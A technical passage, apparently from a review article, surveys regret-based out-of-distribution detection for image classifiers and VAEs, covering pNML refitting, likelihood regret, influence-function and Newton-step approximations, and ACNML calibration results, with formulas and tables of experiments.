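The same paper also reports results on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. About 70% of them had a regret below 0.2, and pNML classified 99% of those correctly. Accuracy was 94.7% for the 90% of images with a regret below about 0.5, and 91.8% for all the images. Roughly a quarter of the predictions were therefore wrong in the 30% of images with the highest regret. The trained model gave similar results when sorted by the same regret, so regret is a useful warning even for someone who keeps the original predictions. However, the researchers did not plot the same accuracy curve for softmax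 confidence, which also separates correct from incorrect answers well on CIFAR-10.

A second experiment replaced some of the training labels with random ones. The network, a wide ResNet trained without regularization or data augmentation, fitted every training set perfectly. The researchers then fine-tuned it for six epochs per label and averaged the results over 300 test images.

| Chance that a training label is random | Accuracy of trained model | Mean regret |
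|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| 40% | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.91 |
| 80% | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 0.09 | 0.89 |

Training accuracy was 100% in every row, so it could not reveal the random labels, but regret did. Regret rises mostly in the first step, then levels off while test accuracy collapses. It is therefore useful for detecting that something is wrong with the labels, but it measures the extent of the problem poorly.

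Adversarial images, which have small changes chosen to cause errors, are a harder case because they can make a network much less accurate without a large increase in regret. The researchers shifted each pixel of 500 test images up or down by a fixed amount, in whichever direction raised the loss of a different network. The largest shift, 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1, cut the trained model's accuracy from 92% to 26%, but mean regret rose only from 0.15 to 0.33. The smallest shift, 0.001, cut accuracy to 88%, and mean regret fell to 0.13.

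### If the network can fit any label

The main objection is that a large network can learn any label for one extra image, which would push every regret toward $\log C$. The random-label experiment supports this objection, since a network that has memorized 50,000 arbitrary labels should be able to learn one more.

Bibas and colleagues raise this objection themselves in the revised version of their paper. They answer that the problem does not occur when the data are "learnable", meaning that the training labels follow a pattern the network can pick up. The random-label table supports them. Only the labels differed between rows, while the network design, the layers updated and the number of steps stayed the same. The recorded probabilities typically summed to about 3 out of a possible 10 with real labels and about 8 with fully random labels. Training images with real labels apparently make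 it harder for the network to fit a wrong label to a similar image than images with memorized random labels do.

Mean regret was even lower in the main CIFAR-10 experiment, at 0.140, far below the maximum of 1. This is the difference between the mean log-loss of pNML, 0.167, and that of the genie, 0.027. The genie is the network refitted with the correct label for each test image, and it still misclassified 1.25% of the images.

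These results answer the objection for one procedure, partly because that procedure gives the added image little influence. Each epoch includes the image once, among 50,000 others. With batches of 128, ten epochs make about 3,900 updates, and the added image is in only ten of them, as one of 128 examples. Training on the other images can therefore reverse its effect on the weights.

With zero steps, the refitted network is the trained network, so the recorded probabilities sum to 1 and every image has a regret of zero. With unlimited steps and every layer free to change, the regret of nearly every image should approach $\log C$. The score is informative only between these extremes, so its meaning depends on the number of steps, as well as the learning rate and the choice of layers.

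The theory allows for this. Fogel and Feder had extended pNML to any training procedure, including SGD with a set batch size and number of iterations. The genie then runs the same procedure on the enlarged training set, and the formula for the best worst-case regret stays the same. But the regret then depends on the training procedure as well as the input. On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, mean regret was 0.14 in the main experiment and 0.49 in the unrandomized row of the table above. The second procedure used a different network, a learning rate ten times higher, and no regularization.

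The researchers did vary the number of layers they refitted, but only to compare predictions. On CIFAR-10, mean log-loss was 0.203 without refitting, 0.173 when they refitted the last two layers, and 0.244 when they refitted all of them, so refitting every layer made the predictions worse than not refitting. Still, regret cannot exceed pNML's log-loss, so mean regret was at most 0.244 even with every layer refitted, which further supports their answer to the objection.

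They also combined the three versions to avoid choosing one. For each label, this "twice universal" learner takes the highest of the three pNML probabilities, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Its log-loss was 0.168, slightly better than the best single version. They did not test it as an OOD detector and left the effect of the number of epochs to future work.

When Zhou and Levine ran their own version on MNIST, refitting a whole small network for five epochs per label, the probability of the added label sometimes swung up and down considerably instead of climbing steadily. They suspected that the random choice of batches caused this. Taking the highest value from the last epoch, instead of the final value, gave less confident predictions. Two runs that differ only in where they stop, or perhaps in the order of the batches, can therefore produce different regrets for the same image.

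### Other ways to limit the refit

Stopping early limits the refitting only crudely. Zhou and Levine, who raise the same objection, suggest allowing only weights within a certain distance of the trained ones, or penalizing large weights. They illustrated the penalty with logistic regression on points in a plane. Without it, the refitted predictions were close to 50:50 almost everywhere away from the training data. As they strengthened the penalty, predictions away from the data became more confident.

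Bibas and Feder (2021), in *Distribution Free Uncertainty for the Minimum Norm Solution of Over-parameterized Linear Regression*, worked out a norm constraint in detail. In linear regression with more parameters than training examples, many weight vectors fit the data exactly, and the minimum-norm solution is the shortest of them. Let $\hat y$ be its prediction for a test input $x$, and let $x_\perp$ be the part of $x$ that is at right angles to all the training inputs. To fit the test label $y$ exactly as well, the squared length of the shortest solution has to grow by

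$$\frac{(y-\hat y)^2}{\lVert x_\perp\rVert^2}$$

Fitting a label that is 1 away from the prediction adds 100 to the squared length of the weight vector if $x_\perp$ has length 0.1, but only 1 if $x_\perp$ has length 1. The model can therefore fit almost any label to an input that points in a new direction with a much smaller increase in length than a familiar input would require. Without a limit on the weight vector's length, the model can fit every label to both kinds of input, so the regret is infinite for both. Bibas and Feder allowed only weight vectors no longer than the minimum-norm solution and derived a finite upper bound on the regret.

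They tried this on curves fitted to eight points. Regret was low near the points and higher in the gaps. A model with 10 parameters had higher regret than models with 20 or 50. The norm of its minimum-norm solution was 295,552, compared with 0.15 and 0.04 for the larger models, so the constraint restricted it far less. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how easily a model can fit an extra label. These results concern linear regression, and the paper did not apply the constraint to image classifiers. *Beyond Ridge Regression for Distribution-Free Data* (2022) replaces the hard limit with a "luckiness" function, which gives some models less weight without excluding them.

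The main remedy in later work on images was to refit only the last layer. Bibas (2024), in *Quantifying the Prediction Uncertainty of Machine Learning Models for Individual Data*, computes the embeddings of the training images once, then trains a new last layer for each possible label of the test image. With the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, one image took 26 seconds on a data-center graphics card.

He compared this regret with softmax confidence and five other detectors, using a measure that combines detection with classification. The measure is the area under a curve that plots the share of ID images both accepted and correctly classified against the share of OOD images accepted, as the threshold varies. This area cannot exceed the classifier's accuracy, which was 0.96 for the CIFAR-10 network and 0.79 for the CIFAR-100 network.

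| ID set | OOD set | Softmax confidence | Best of five others | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN scenes | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN scenes | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-100 | Noise | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.76 |

Regret scores highest in every row and close to the maximum in most. Its lead over softmax confidence ranges from 0.02 to 0.80, and the largest lead is largely because the baseline performed badly. This CIFAR-10 network, a DenseNet, was more confident about noise than about real photographs, whereas softmax confidence on another CIFAR-10 DenseNet had detected noise well. The lead on scenes is more convincing, at 0.12 for both ID sets. In a further test on photographs of faces, regret again did best on scenes and house numbers, but a detector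 trained with extra OOD images beat it on noise.

None of these experiments used a near-OOD set. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* does not show how label-by-label training performs on one either, because it tests a version of pNML that replaces the refitting with a formula for the last layer.

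## Refitting an image model without labels (likelihood regret, 2020)

Refitting a classifier for every possible label requires labeled training data. In *Likelihood Regret*, Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) measured a similar hindsight gap for a variational autoencoder trained on unlabeled images.

### Variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two neural networks. The encoder turns an image $x$ into a Gaussian distribution $q_\phi(z|x)$ over a short list of numbers $z$, called the latent code, by outputting a mean and a variance for each number. The decoder turns a code back into a distribution over images, $p_\theta(x|z)$. Combined with a fixed prior $p(z)$ over codes, the decoder gives every possible image a probability $p_\theta(x)$, the image's likelihood. Computing it exactly would mean integrating over all codes, so training maximizes a lower bound on its logarithm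 instead:

$$\mathcal{L}(x;\theta,\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z|x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x|z)\big]-D_{KL}\big[q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big]\;\le\;\log p_\theta(x)$$

The first term is high if the decoder can reconstruct the image from its code. The second penalizes codes that are unusual under the prior. VAEs are still widely used to find anomalies in unlabeled data, according to *Mitigating the reconstruction-detection trade-off in VAE-based unsupervised anomaly detection* (Senellart, Solal and colleagues, 2026).

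### Why likelihood is a poor score

Generative models often give images unlike their training data a higher likelihood than images like it, which makes likelihood alone an unreliable detection score. When Xiao and colleagues trained a VAE on CIFAR-10, its likelihood had an AUROC of 19.3% against house numbers from SVHN and 0.8% against MNIST digits. The VAE gave nearly every digit a higher likelihood than nearly every CIFAR-10 photograph. Glow and PixelCNN, two other kinds of generative model, also gave house numbers a higher average likelihood than CIFAR-10 test images. Likelihood did work in the opposite direction, where a VAE trained on SVHN detected CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of 98.2%.

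Part of the reason is that a very likely outcome can still be atypical. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 flips is all heads, with a log-loss of 10.5 nats. The average sequence has about ten tails and a log-loss of 32.5 nats, so a detector that flags unlikely sequences would never flag all heads. For images from any source $Q$, the average log-likelihood is $-H(Q)-D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,p_\theta)$, where $H$ is the entropy. A source of simple images has low entropy, so its images can score higher than the training images even if the model has learned the training distribution perfectly. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) builds on this role of entropy and corrects the ordering on ten pairs of datasets by perturbing OOD images more strongly than ID images.

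Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, add an explanation based on features. They trained one VAE on MNIST and another on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothing, and found that their early layers had learned much the same features. These generic features are enough to reconstruct images of either kind, and they dominate the likelihood. Chauhan, U and colleagues (2021), in *Robust outlier detection by de-biasing VAE likelihoods*, showed that brightness also affects the likelihood. Even if a VAE reconstructs two images perfectly, it can give them different likelihoods because one has more mid-gray pixels.

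### The score

Likelihood regret is the amount by which the lower bound rises when the encoder's output is optimized for the test image alone. Let $\theta^*$ be the trained decoder and $\tau^*(x)$ the means and variances that the trained encoder outputs for $x$. Then

$$LR(x)=\max_{\tau}\,\mathcal{L}(x;\theta^*,\tau)-\mathcal{L}(x;\theta^*,\tau^*(x))$$

Xiao and colleagues compute it as follows:

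1. Estimate the log-likelihood of the test image with the trained VAE.
2. Copy the encoder and freeze the decoder.
3. Take 100 gradient steps on the copied encoder's weights to raise the bound for this one image.
4. Estimate the log-likelihood again with the new encoder, and subtract the first estimate.

A second version leaves the encoder's weights alone and adjusts the means and variances directly, in 300 steps.

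Refitting the encoder to an ID image should raise the image's estimated likelihood only slightly, because training has already tuned the encoder on thousands of similar images. An OOD image leaves more room for improvement, even if the VAE reconstructs it well before refitting.

The name is slightly misleading, because refitting the encoder does not change the image's likelihood under the model. As Havtorn and colleagues recall, the bound falls short of $\log p_\theta(x)$ by exactly the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true distribution of codes given the image, $p_\theta(z|x)$. With the decoder frozen, $\log p_\theta(x)$ cancels:

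$$LR(x)=D_{KL}\big[q_{\tau^*}\,\|\,p_{\theta^*}(z|x)\big]-D_{KL}\big[q_{\hat\tau}\,\|\,p_{\theta^*}(z|x)\big]$$

Here $\hat\tau$ is the optimized output. The score therefore measures the encoder's avoidable error on this image, which helps explain how it can work where likelihood fails. For example, suppose the code is one number with a standard Gaussian prior, and the decoder adds Gaussian noise of variance 1 to the code. The correct distribution of codes for an input $x$ then has mean $x/2$ and variance 1/2. If the encoder outputs the correct variance, the likelihood regret is $(0.6-0.5)^2=0.01$ nats when it outputs a mean of 0.6 for $x=1$, and $(2.5-4)^2=2.25$ nats when it outputs a mean of 2.5 for $x=8$.

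The estimates in steps 1 and 4, however, average over several sampled codes, which gives a tighter bound than $\mathcal{L}$. With enough samples, both estimates approach the same $\log p_\theta(x)$ whatever the encoder does, and the difference between them shrinks to zero for every image. The score therefore works only if the samples are few enough to leave the estimates loose.

Freezing the decoder is essential. When Xiao and colleagues refitted the decoder as well, AUROC on SVHN fell from 87.5% to 19.5%, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set. A decoder that is also refitted can fit almost any single image, just as a large classifier can fit any label for one extra image.

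### How it differs from the pNML regret

Both scores compare a trained model with one refitted in hindsight, but they differ in almost everything else.

| | pNML regret | Likelihood regret |
|---|---|---|
| Data for the refit | Training set plus the test input with a possible label | Test image only |
| Refits per input | One for each class | One |
| Score | Log of the refitted probabilities' sum over all labels | Gain in the bound for the image itself |
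| Guarantee | Smallest possible worst-case regret | None |

Likelihood regret is closer to the trained model's own regret on the outcome that actually occurs, $\log(g_y/p_0(y))$. In a VAE the outcome is the image itself, which is already known, so there is no need to consider alternatives. A true counterpart of the pNML regret would sum refitted probabilities over all $256^{3072}$ possible images in the CIFAR-10 format. Xiao and colleagues took the word "regret" from online learning and did not claim a minimax property.

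The reference model in likelihood regret also fits only the test example, which Fogel and Feder did not allow their genie to do. The training data affect the refit only through the frozen decoder and the starting point of the optimization. The method therefore relies on the short latent code to keep the refit from succeeding equally well on every image.

### The 2020 experiments

Xiao and colleagues trained small convolutional VAEs on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and compared likelihood regret with several other scores that need no labels. One of these, the likelihood ratio, subtracts the log-likelihood under a second VAE, which is trained on images with some pixels randomly replaced and is meant to capture only the background. Another, input complexity, corrects the likelihood for how well a format such as PNG compresses the image. The table gives AUROC in percent for the version of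 likelihood regret that refits the encoder's weights. KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters, LSUN contains scenes, and CelebA contains faces.

| ID set | OOD set | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Input complexity (PNG) | Likelihood regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 20.1 | 92.4 | 94.6 | 98.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | KMNIST | 73.1 | 98.3 | 70.8 | 99.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Noise | 100 | 100 | 45.3 | 100 |
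| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 0.8 | 79.2 | 99.4 | 99.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | 7.4 | 80.7 | 99.2 | 99.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 19.3 | 26.5 | 91.2 | 87.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 49.4 | 63.2 | 62.4 | 69.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 46.5 | 44.7 | 64.1 | 71.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 100 | 100 | 3.2 | 99.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Single-color images | 25.8 | 47.0 | 100 | 97.4 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.2 | 93.6 | 52.4 | 92.4 |

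Likelihood regret is not always the best score. Input complexity beats it by 3.7 points on house numbers, and plain likelihood beats it by 5.8 points when SVHN is the ID set. But likelihood regret is more consistent than the other three scores, each of which falls below chance on at least one pair. Input complexity fails on noise because a VAE's likelihoods are close together. Under the CIFAR-10 VAE, noise takes only 1.86 more bits per pixel value than real photographs, compared with 5.33 more under Glow, so the correction for noise's poor compressibility outweighs the gap.

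Likelihood regret beats the other methods on scenes and faces, but its scores of 69% and 71% are poor for datasets that share no task with CIFAR-10. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to similar textures, which a model without class labels has trouble telling apart. They did not test CIFAR-100 as the OOD set for CIFAR-10.

They also tried a network with four times as many channels, and AUROC on house numbers fell from 87.5% to 79.0%. The larger VAE had overfitted, so the encoder was less accurate on new ID images, which then gained more from refitting.

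### Cost per image

Computing a score took less than 0.3 seconds on average, about as long as one of the likelihood estimates. That is much faster than refitting a classifier for every label, which takes 17 minutes or more, but slow for a detector. Cai and Li (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models*, measured 0.4 to 0.7 seconds per small image, compared with 0.002 to 0.004 seconds for plain likelihood. Neither version of likelihood regret was consistently slower in their timings. For faces of 128×128 pixels, refitting the encoder took 3.6 seconds.

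Each image also needs its own optimization, which makes batching images to save time harder. *The Exponentially Tilted Gaussian Prior for Variational Autoencoders* (Floto, Kremer and Nica, 2021) avoids refitting by training the VAE with a different prior, which spreads the codes over a sphere.

### Did the advantage hold?

The likelihood regret result held up on small images of very different kinds, but not on larger photographs. This evidence comes from researchers who were proposing rival methods, although two of the teams worked from the original code.

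With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, Cai and Li found that likelihood regret had the highest average AUROC, 92.6% over nine OOD sets. Their own method, which gives the VAE an extra channel showing outlines and fine detail, averaged 90.6%. Likelihood regret also led on Fashion-MNIST, with 99.4%. But individual results differed greatly from those in the 2020 paper. AUROC rose from 87.5% to 95.9% on house numbers and fell from 69.1% to 40.3% on LSUN scenes, which is worse than chance. Plain likelihood rose from 49.4% to 92.6% on the same scenes, so the two teams probably prepared the images or trained the VAEs differently. The version of likelihood regret that adjusts only the means and variances averaged 69.6%.

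The ranking reversed when Cai and Li trained on CelebA faces at 128×128 pixels and used photographs of plants and animals, places, scenes and textures as OOD sets. Likelihood regret averaged 87.7%, compared with 95.2% for plain likelihood and 98.4% for their own method. They suggest that a VAE overfits small datasets but not larger ones, and that this overfitting is what lets likelihood regret find a large gain on OOD images. Xiao and colleagues had instead blamed overfitting for making the score worse. Neither team isolated the effect of overfitting.

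Chauhan and colleagues ran a broader comparison, in which nine datasets took turns as ID and OOD sets. Their own score standardizes each image's contrast, then divides the likelihood by the value that a perfect reconstruction would receive. On average it matched or beat likelihood regret, and it was 50 to 100 times faster. Nearly every method did poorly with CIFAR-10 as the ID set. Cai and Li's average was higher, at 92.6%, but eight of their nine OOD sets contained digits, letters, clothing, noise or plain colors, whereas Chauhan and colleagues used mostly photographs. The higher average is therefore weak evidence of how well a method can tell one kind of photograph from another.

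Huang, He and Lui (2024), in *Rethinking Test-time Likelihood*, used the 2020 paper's small VAE design without refitting. They combined the reconstruction error with the lengths of the encoder's mean and variance vectors, and reached 99% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. They list likelihood regret at 88%, which matches the 2020 figure and appears to come from that paper. Against CIFAR-100, a near-OOD set, their best score was only 62%, and they give no figure for likelihood regret there.

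None of these papers directly compares likelihood regret with softmax confidence, which needs a classifier trained on labels. Havtorn and colleagues list AUROCs of 98.8% for likelihood regret and 73.4% for softmax confidence on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST. They took these numbers from separate papers that used different networks, so the 25-point gap may not be due to the scoring method alone.

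## Influence functions and amortized approximations

Refitting a classifier for every possible label takes minutes per image, so in 2020 two groups looked for ways to estimate the refitted probabilities without going back through the training set. Fogel and colleagues replaced each refit with a single step on the last layer. Zhou and Levine still briefly refitted the whole network, but used a probability distribution over the weights in place of the training data.

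### One gradient step per label

The simpler of the two single-step methods assumes a label $y$ for the test image and takes one gradient descent step on that image's loss alone. As with full refitting, the score is the sum, over all labels, of the probability that the updated layer assigns to the assumed label.

For a softmax layer without a bias, let $h$ be the embedding, $p_j$ the original probability of class $j$, and $\eta$ the learning rate. The step raises the logit of the assumed label $y$ by $\eta(1-p_y)\lVert h\rVert^2$ and lowers the logit of every other class $j$ by $\eta\,p_j\lVert h\rVert^2$. The score therefore depends only on the original probabilities and the length of the embedding. It doesn't measure whether the assumed label conflicts with the training images, which regret is supposed to capture. OOD embeddings also tend to be shorter than ID ones, which makes the step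 smaller for the images the score should flag.

### One Newton step per label

The second method reintroduces the training data through influence functions, a technique from robust statistics. These functions estimate how a fitted model would change if one training example had slightly more or less weight. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) used them to trace a neural network's predictions back to individual training images.

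Let $R(\theta)$ be the average training loss and $\theta^*$ the trained weights, which minimize it. Now add the test input with an assumed label $y$ and a small weight $\varepsilon$. The new weights minimize $R(\theta)+\varepsilon\,\ell_y(\theta)$, where $\ell_y(\theta)=-\log p_\theta(y|x)$. Write $\mathbf g$ for the gradient of $\ell_y$ at $\theta^*$ (in bold, because $g_y$ already stands for the genie's probability) and $H$ for the Hessian of $R$, its matrix of second derivatives. The gradient of $R$ is zero at $\theta^*$, so to first order the change in weights $\Delta$ satisfies

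$$H\Delta+\varepsilon\,\mathbf g\approx 0,\qquad \Delta\approx-\varepsilon H^{-1}\mathbf g$$

This is a step of Newton's method. It changes the loss on the added example by about $\mathbf g^\top\Delta=-\varepsilon\,\mathbf g^\top H^{-1}\mathbf g$. Since the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability, the refitted probability is approximately

$$\tilde p_y=p_y\,\exp\!\big(\varepsilon\,\mathbf g^\top H^{-1}\mathbf g\big)$$

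The gradient gives the direction in which the weights must move to fit the label, and it is longer if the model gave the label a low probability. The Hessian describes how fast the training loss rises when the weights move in each direction. If many training images constrain the gradient's direction, the exponent is small and the probability hardly changes. If few do, the model can fit the label with little increase in training loss. With a positive definite $H$, the exponent is never negative, so the probabilities sum to at least 1, as they do after an exact refit.

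With two classes and a single weight vector in the last layer, the exponent is $\varepsilon(1-p_y)^2\,h^\top H^{-1}h$. Suppose two images both get probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and so have the same softmax confidence of 0.9, but $\varepsilon h^\top H^{-1}h$ is 0.1 for the first and 2 for the second. The first image's probabilities become 0.901 and 0.108, which sum to 1.01. The second image's become 0.918 and 0.505, which sum to 1.42.

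### Damping and the weight of the new example

$H$ may have no inverse. For example, if a feature is zero for every training image, the training loss is flat in the direction of that feature's weights. Fogel and colleagues therefore added a damping term $\lambda I$ to $H$, with $\lambda=0.0001$. Koh and Liang also added this term and note that it corresponds to an $L_2$ penalty on the weights.

Damping matters most for unusual images. If an image's gradient lies entirely in a flat direction, its exponent is $\varepsilon\lVert\mathbf g\rVert^2/\lambda$, so making $\lambda$ ten times larger makes the exponent ten times smaller. The problem is worse with a very accurate classifier. In the two-class case, each training image contributes to $H$ in proportion to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but only 0.001 at 0.999.

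The other free choice is $\varepsilon$. An exact refit gives the new example the same weight as each of the $N$ training examples, so $\varepsilon=1/N$. Fogel and colleagues instead found the largest $\varepsilon$ at which none of the estimated probabilities exceeds 1, and used half of it. They do not specify whether each image had its own $\varepsilon$ or all images shared one. If a single value had to keep the probabilities for the OOD test images within this limit too, then those images influenced the score.

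Linear regression shows why the formula needs such a limit. Let $L=x^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x$ be the leverage of $x$, where the rows of $X$ are the training inputs. Leverage is large when $x$ points in a direction in which the training inputs vary little. Bibas works out the exact refit in his thesis, and it follows that the refitted densities integrate to $1+L$ over all possible labels. The Newton step with $\varepsilon=1/N$ gives $1/\sqrt{1-2L}$ instead. At $L=0.01$ both are 1.01. At $L=0.4$ they are 1.40 and 2.24, and at $L=0.5$ the approximation becomes infinite. The Newton step is therefore accurate for familiar inputs but overestimates the integral for unusual ones. This need not hurt a detector, since the exact and approximate values both increase with $L$ and rank inputs the same way until the approximation breaks down.

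For neural networks, the evidence is indirect. Koh and Liang trained a small convolutional network on a tenth of MNIST, removed influential training images one at a time, and retrained. The predicted and actual changes in the loss on a test image had a correlation of 0.86, even though training had not converged. But removing one digit from thousands is a smaller change than adding a picture of a shoe labeled "7", and Koh and Liang caution that influence functions depend on the model not changing too much.

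The method needs little computation per image because it inverts $H$ only once. In the ten-class experiment, the last layer had 128 inputs and ten outputs, so $H$ was a 1,280 × 1,280 matrix (slightly larger with biases). After the inversion, the detector needs only ten small gradients per image and no training data.

### Digits against clothing

Fogel and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST to 98.6% accuracy and scored 1,000 MNIST test images and 1,000 pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. In a second experiment, they trained the same design to tell sixes from nines, reaching 99.75% accuracy. They scored 1,000 sixes and nines, 974 eights, and 1,000 pictures of clothing. The gradient step used the same learning rate as training, 0.01.

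The published results include means and standard deviations but no AUROC. As a rough substitute, the last column of the table gives a separation calculated from the published values. It is the difference between the ID and OOD means divided by the square root of the average of the two variances.

| Classifier | OOD set | Score | ID mean | OOD mean | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten digits | Clothing | Softmax confidence | 0.987 | 0.741 | 1.6 |
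| Ten digits | Clothing | Sum after gradient step | 1.012 | 1.354 | 0.9 |
| Ten digits | Clothing | Sum after Newton step | 1.042 | 1.518 | 2.1 |
| Six or nine | Eights | Softmax confidence | 0.995 | 0.931 | 0.7 |
| Six or nine | Eights | Sum after gradient step | 1.005 | 1.099 | 0.9 |
| Six or nine | Eights | Sum after Newton step | 1.018 | 1.122 | 1.2 |
| Six or nine | Clothing | Softmax confidence | 0.995 | 0.899 | 1.0 |
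| Six or nine | Clothing | Sum after gradient step | 1.005 | 1.233 | 1.4 |
| Six or nine | Clothing | Sum after Newton step | 1.018 | 1.171 | 1.8 |

The Newton step gives the largest separation in all three comparisons. The gradient step does worse than plain softmax confidence with the ten-digit classifier, but better with the two-digit one. On clothing, the gradient step gives the two-digit classifier a higher mean sum than the Newton step does (1.233 against 1.171), but with twice the standard deviation.

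The eights come closest to a near-OOD test here because they are handwritten digits from the same source as the training images, although Fogel and colleagues class them as an additional in-distribution set. Every score separates the eights less well than it does clothing, and the Newton step does only modestly better than softmax confidence.

Another possible score is the largest label probability after each has been divided by their sum. After the Newton step, this score separates digits from clothing better than the sum does for the ten-digit classifier (2.5 against 2.1), but for the two-digit classifier it is slightly worse than the sum on both OOD sets. After the gradient step, it roughly ties with softmax confidence in the ten-digit test, at 1.6. How the probabilities are summarized can therefore matter as much as which step is used.

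The separation is only a proxy for AUROC. Separations of 2.1, 1.6 and 0.9 would correspond to AUROCs of about 93%, 87% and 75% if the scores were normally distributed, but the scores are far from normal. The gradient-step sum can't be less than 1, and on ID digits it averages 1.012 with a standard deviation of 0.120, so nearly all the digits must score close to 1 while a few score much higher. Those few inflate the variance and lower the separation but may barely affect AUROC, so the gradient step could rank images better than its separation of 0.9 suggests.

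Fogel and colleagues concluded that the Newton step detects OOD examples effectively and separates the two sets much more clearly than the gradient step. Their results support the comparison between the two steps, at least for the ten-digit classifier. They did not test other detectors, and left comparison with them and the effect of $\lambda$ and $\varepsilon$ to future work.

### A distribution over weights in place of the training set (ACNML, 2020)

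Zhou and Levine called their method amortized conditional normalized maximum likelihood (ACNML). It is "amortized" because it goes through the training data once and reuses the result for all later test images.

During a refit, the training set's only job is to penalize weights that fit it badly. By Bayes' rule, the posterior distribution over weights is proportional to a prior times the likelihood of the training labels. Its logarithm can therefore replace the training loss, with the prior acting as a regularizer. The exact posterior of a neural network is out of reach, so ACNML uses an approximation $q(\theta)$, usually a Gaussian:

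1. Train the network and compute $q(\theta)$ from the training data. This happens once.
2. For a test image $x$ and a possible label $y$, start at the mean of $q$ and take a few gradient steps to maximize $\log p_\theta(y|x)+\log q(\theta)$.
3. Record the probability that the resulting network gives to $y$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every other label, then divide each recorded probability by their sum.

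If $q$ has mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, then $\log q(\theta)$ equals $-\tfrac12(\theta-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\theta-\mu)$ plus a constant. Weights that the training data determine precisely have small variances, so moving them lowers $\log q$ sharply. If $\Sigma$ is $(NH)^{-1}$, one full step from the mean changes the weights by $-\tfrac1N H^{-1}\mathbf g$, which is the Newton step of the previous method with $\varepsilon=1/N$. ACNML takes five or ten scaled-down steps of this kind and then runs the image through the updated network, so its recorded probabilities cannot exceed 1. The influence-function formula can give values above 1 because it extrapolates from the original network.

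Zhou and Levine adapted an existing theorem to show that the error in the refitted weights under this kind of quadratic approximation shrinks roughly as $1/N^2$, where $N$ is the size of the training set. The theorem assumes a smooth, convex training loss, so it doesn't cover neural networks.

They tried several approximate posteriors. SWAG-D fits a Gaussian with independent weights to the path of the weights late in training. KFAC-Laplace centers a Gaussian on the trained weights and derives its covariance from an approximate Hessian. For SWAG-D they also had to choose a temperature $\alpha$, which divides $\log q$, so with a larger $\alpha$ the training data constrain the model less. They used the largest value that didn't noticeably hurt accuracy or log-loss on ID validation images, which was 0.5 for one network and 1.5 for another. Like $\varepsilon$ and the number of fine-tuning epochs,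 $\alpha$ controls how freely the model can fit the extra label.

Scoring one CIFAR-10 image took 0.37 seconds with VGG16 and 1.1 seconds with a wide ResNet. This is more than 100 times faster than even one epoch of full refitting per label, but still about 280 times slower than an ordinary prediction. The time does not depend on the size of the training set, but it grows in proportion to the number of classes. The last-layer formula that Bibas and colleagues derived in 2021 needs no per-image optimization.

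### Calibration under shift

Zhou and Levine judged ACNML mainly by its calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Formally, $P(\hat y=y\mid c)=c$ for every confidence $c$, where $\hat y$ is the predicted label and $y$ the true one. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that newer networks made fewer errors than older ones but were worse calibrated. One of the simplest remedies, temperature scaling, was often the most effective. It divides all logits by one constant chosen on held-out data.

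Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a classifier is from this ideal. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and computes

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_i P(i)\,\lvert o_i-e_i\rvert$$

where $P(i)$ is the share of predictions in bin $i$, $o_i$ is their accuracy and $e_i$ is their average confidence. If half the predictions have an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.85, and the other half have 0.70 and 0.68, the ECE is 0.06. Zhou and Levine used twenty bins of equal size. They also reported the Brier score, which is based on the squared error of the probabilities and reflects both accuracy and calibration.

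The first test used MNIST digits rotated by increasing angles. At large rotations, ACNML had clearly lower ECE and a better Brier score than both the ordinary network and an average over networks drawn from the same posterior. On upright or slightly rotated digits, it was underconfident and worse calibrated than the others.

The second test used CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 corruptions such as blur to the CIFAR-10 test images at several levels of severity. ACNML was again much better calibrated than the alternatives at the most severe levels, with similar accuracy and a slightly better Brier score. This held for VGG16, for a version of it with dropout, and for the wide ResNet. The results on uncorrupted CIFAR-10 images were mixed:

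| Method | ECE, VGG16 (%) | ECE, wide ResNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prediction | 4.30 | 0.99 |
| Average over SWAG-D posterior | 2.84 | 0.42 |
| ACNML with SWAG-D | 1.15 | 1.22 |
| Average over KFAC-Laplace posterior | 0.97 | 1.11 |
| ACNML with KFAC-Laplace | 3.61 | not tested |

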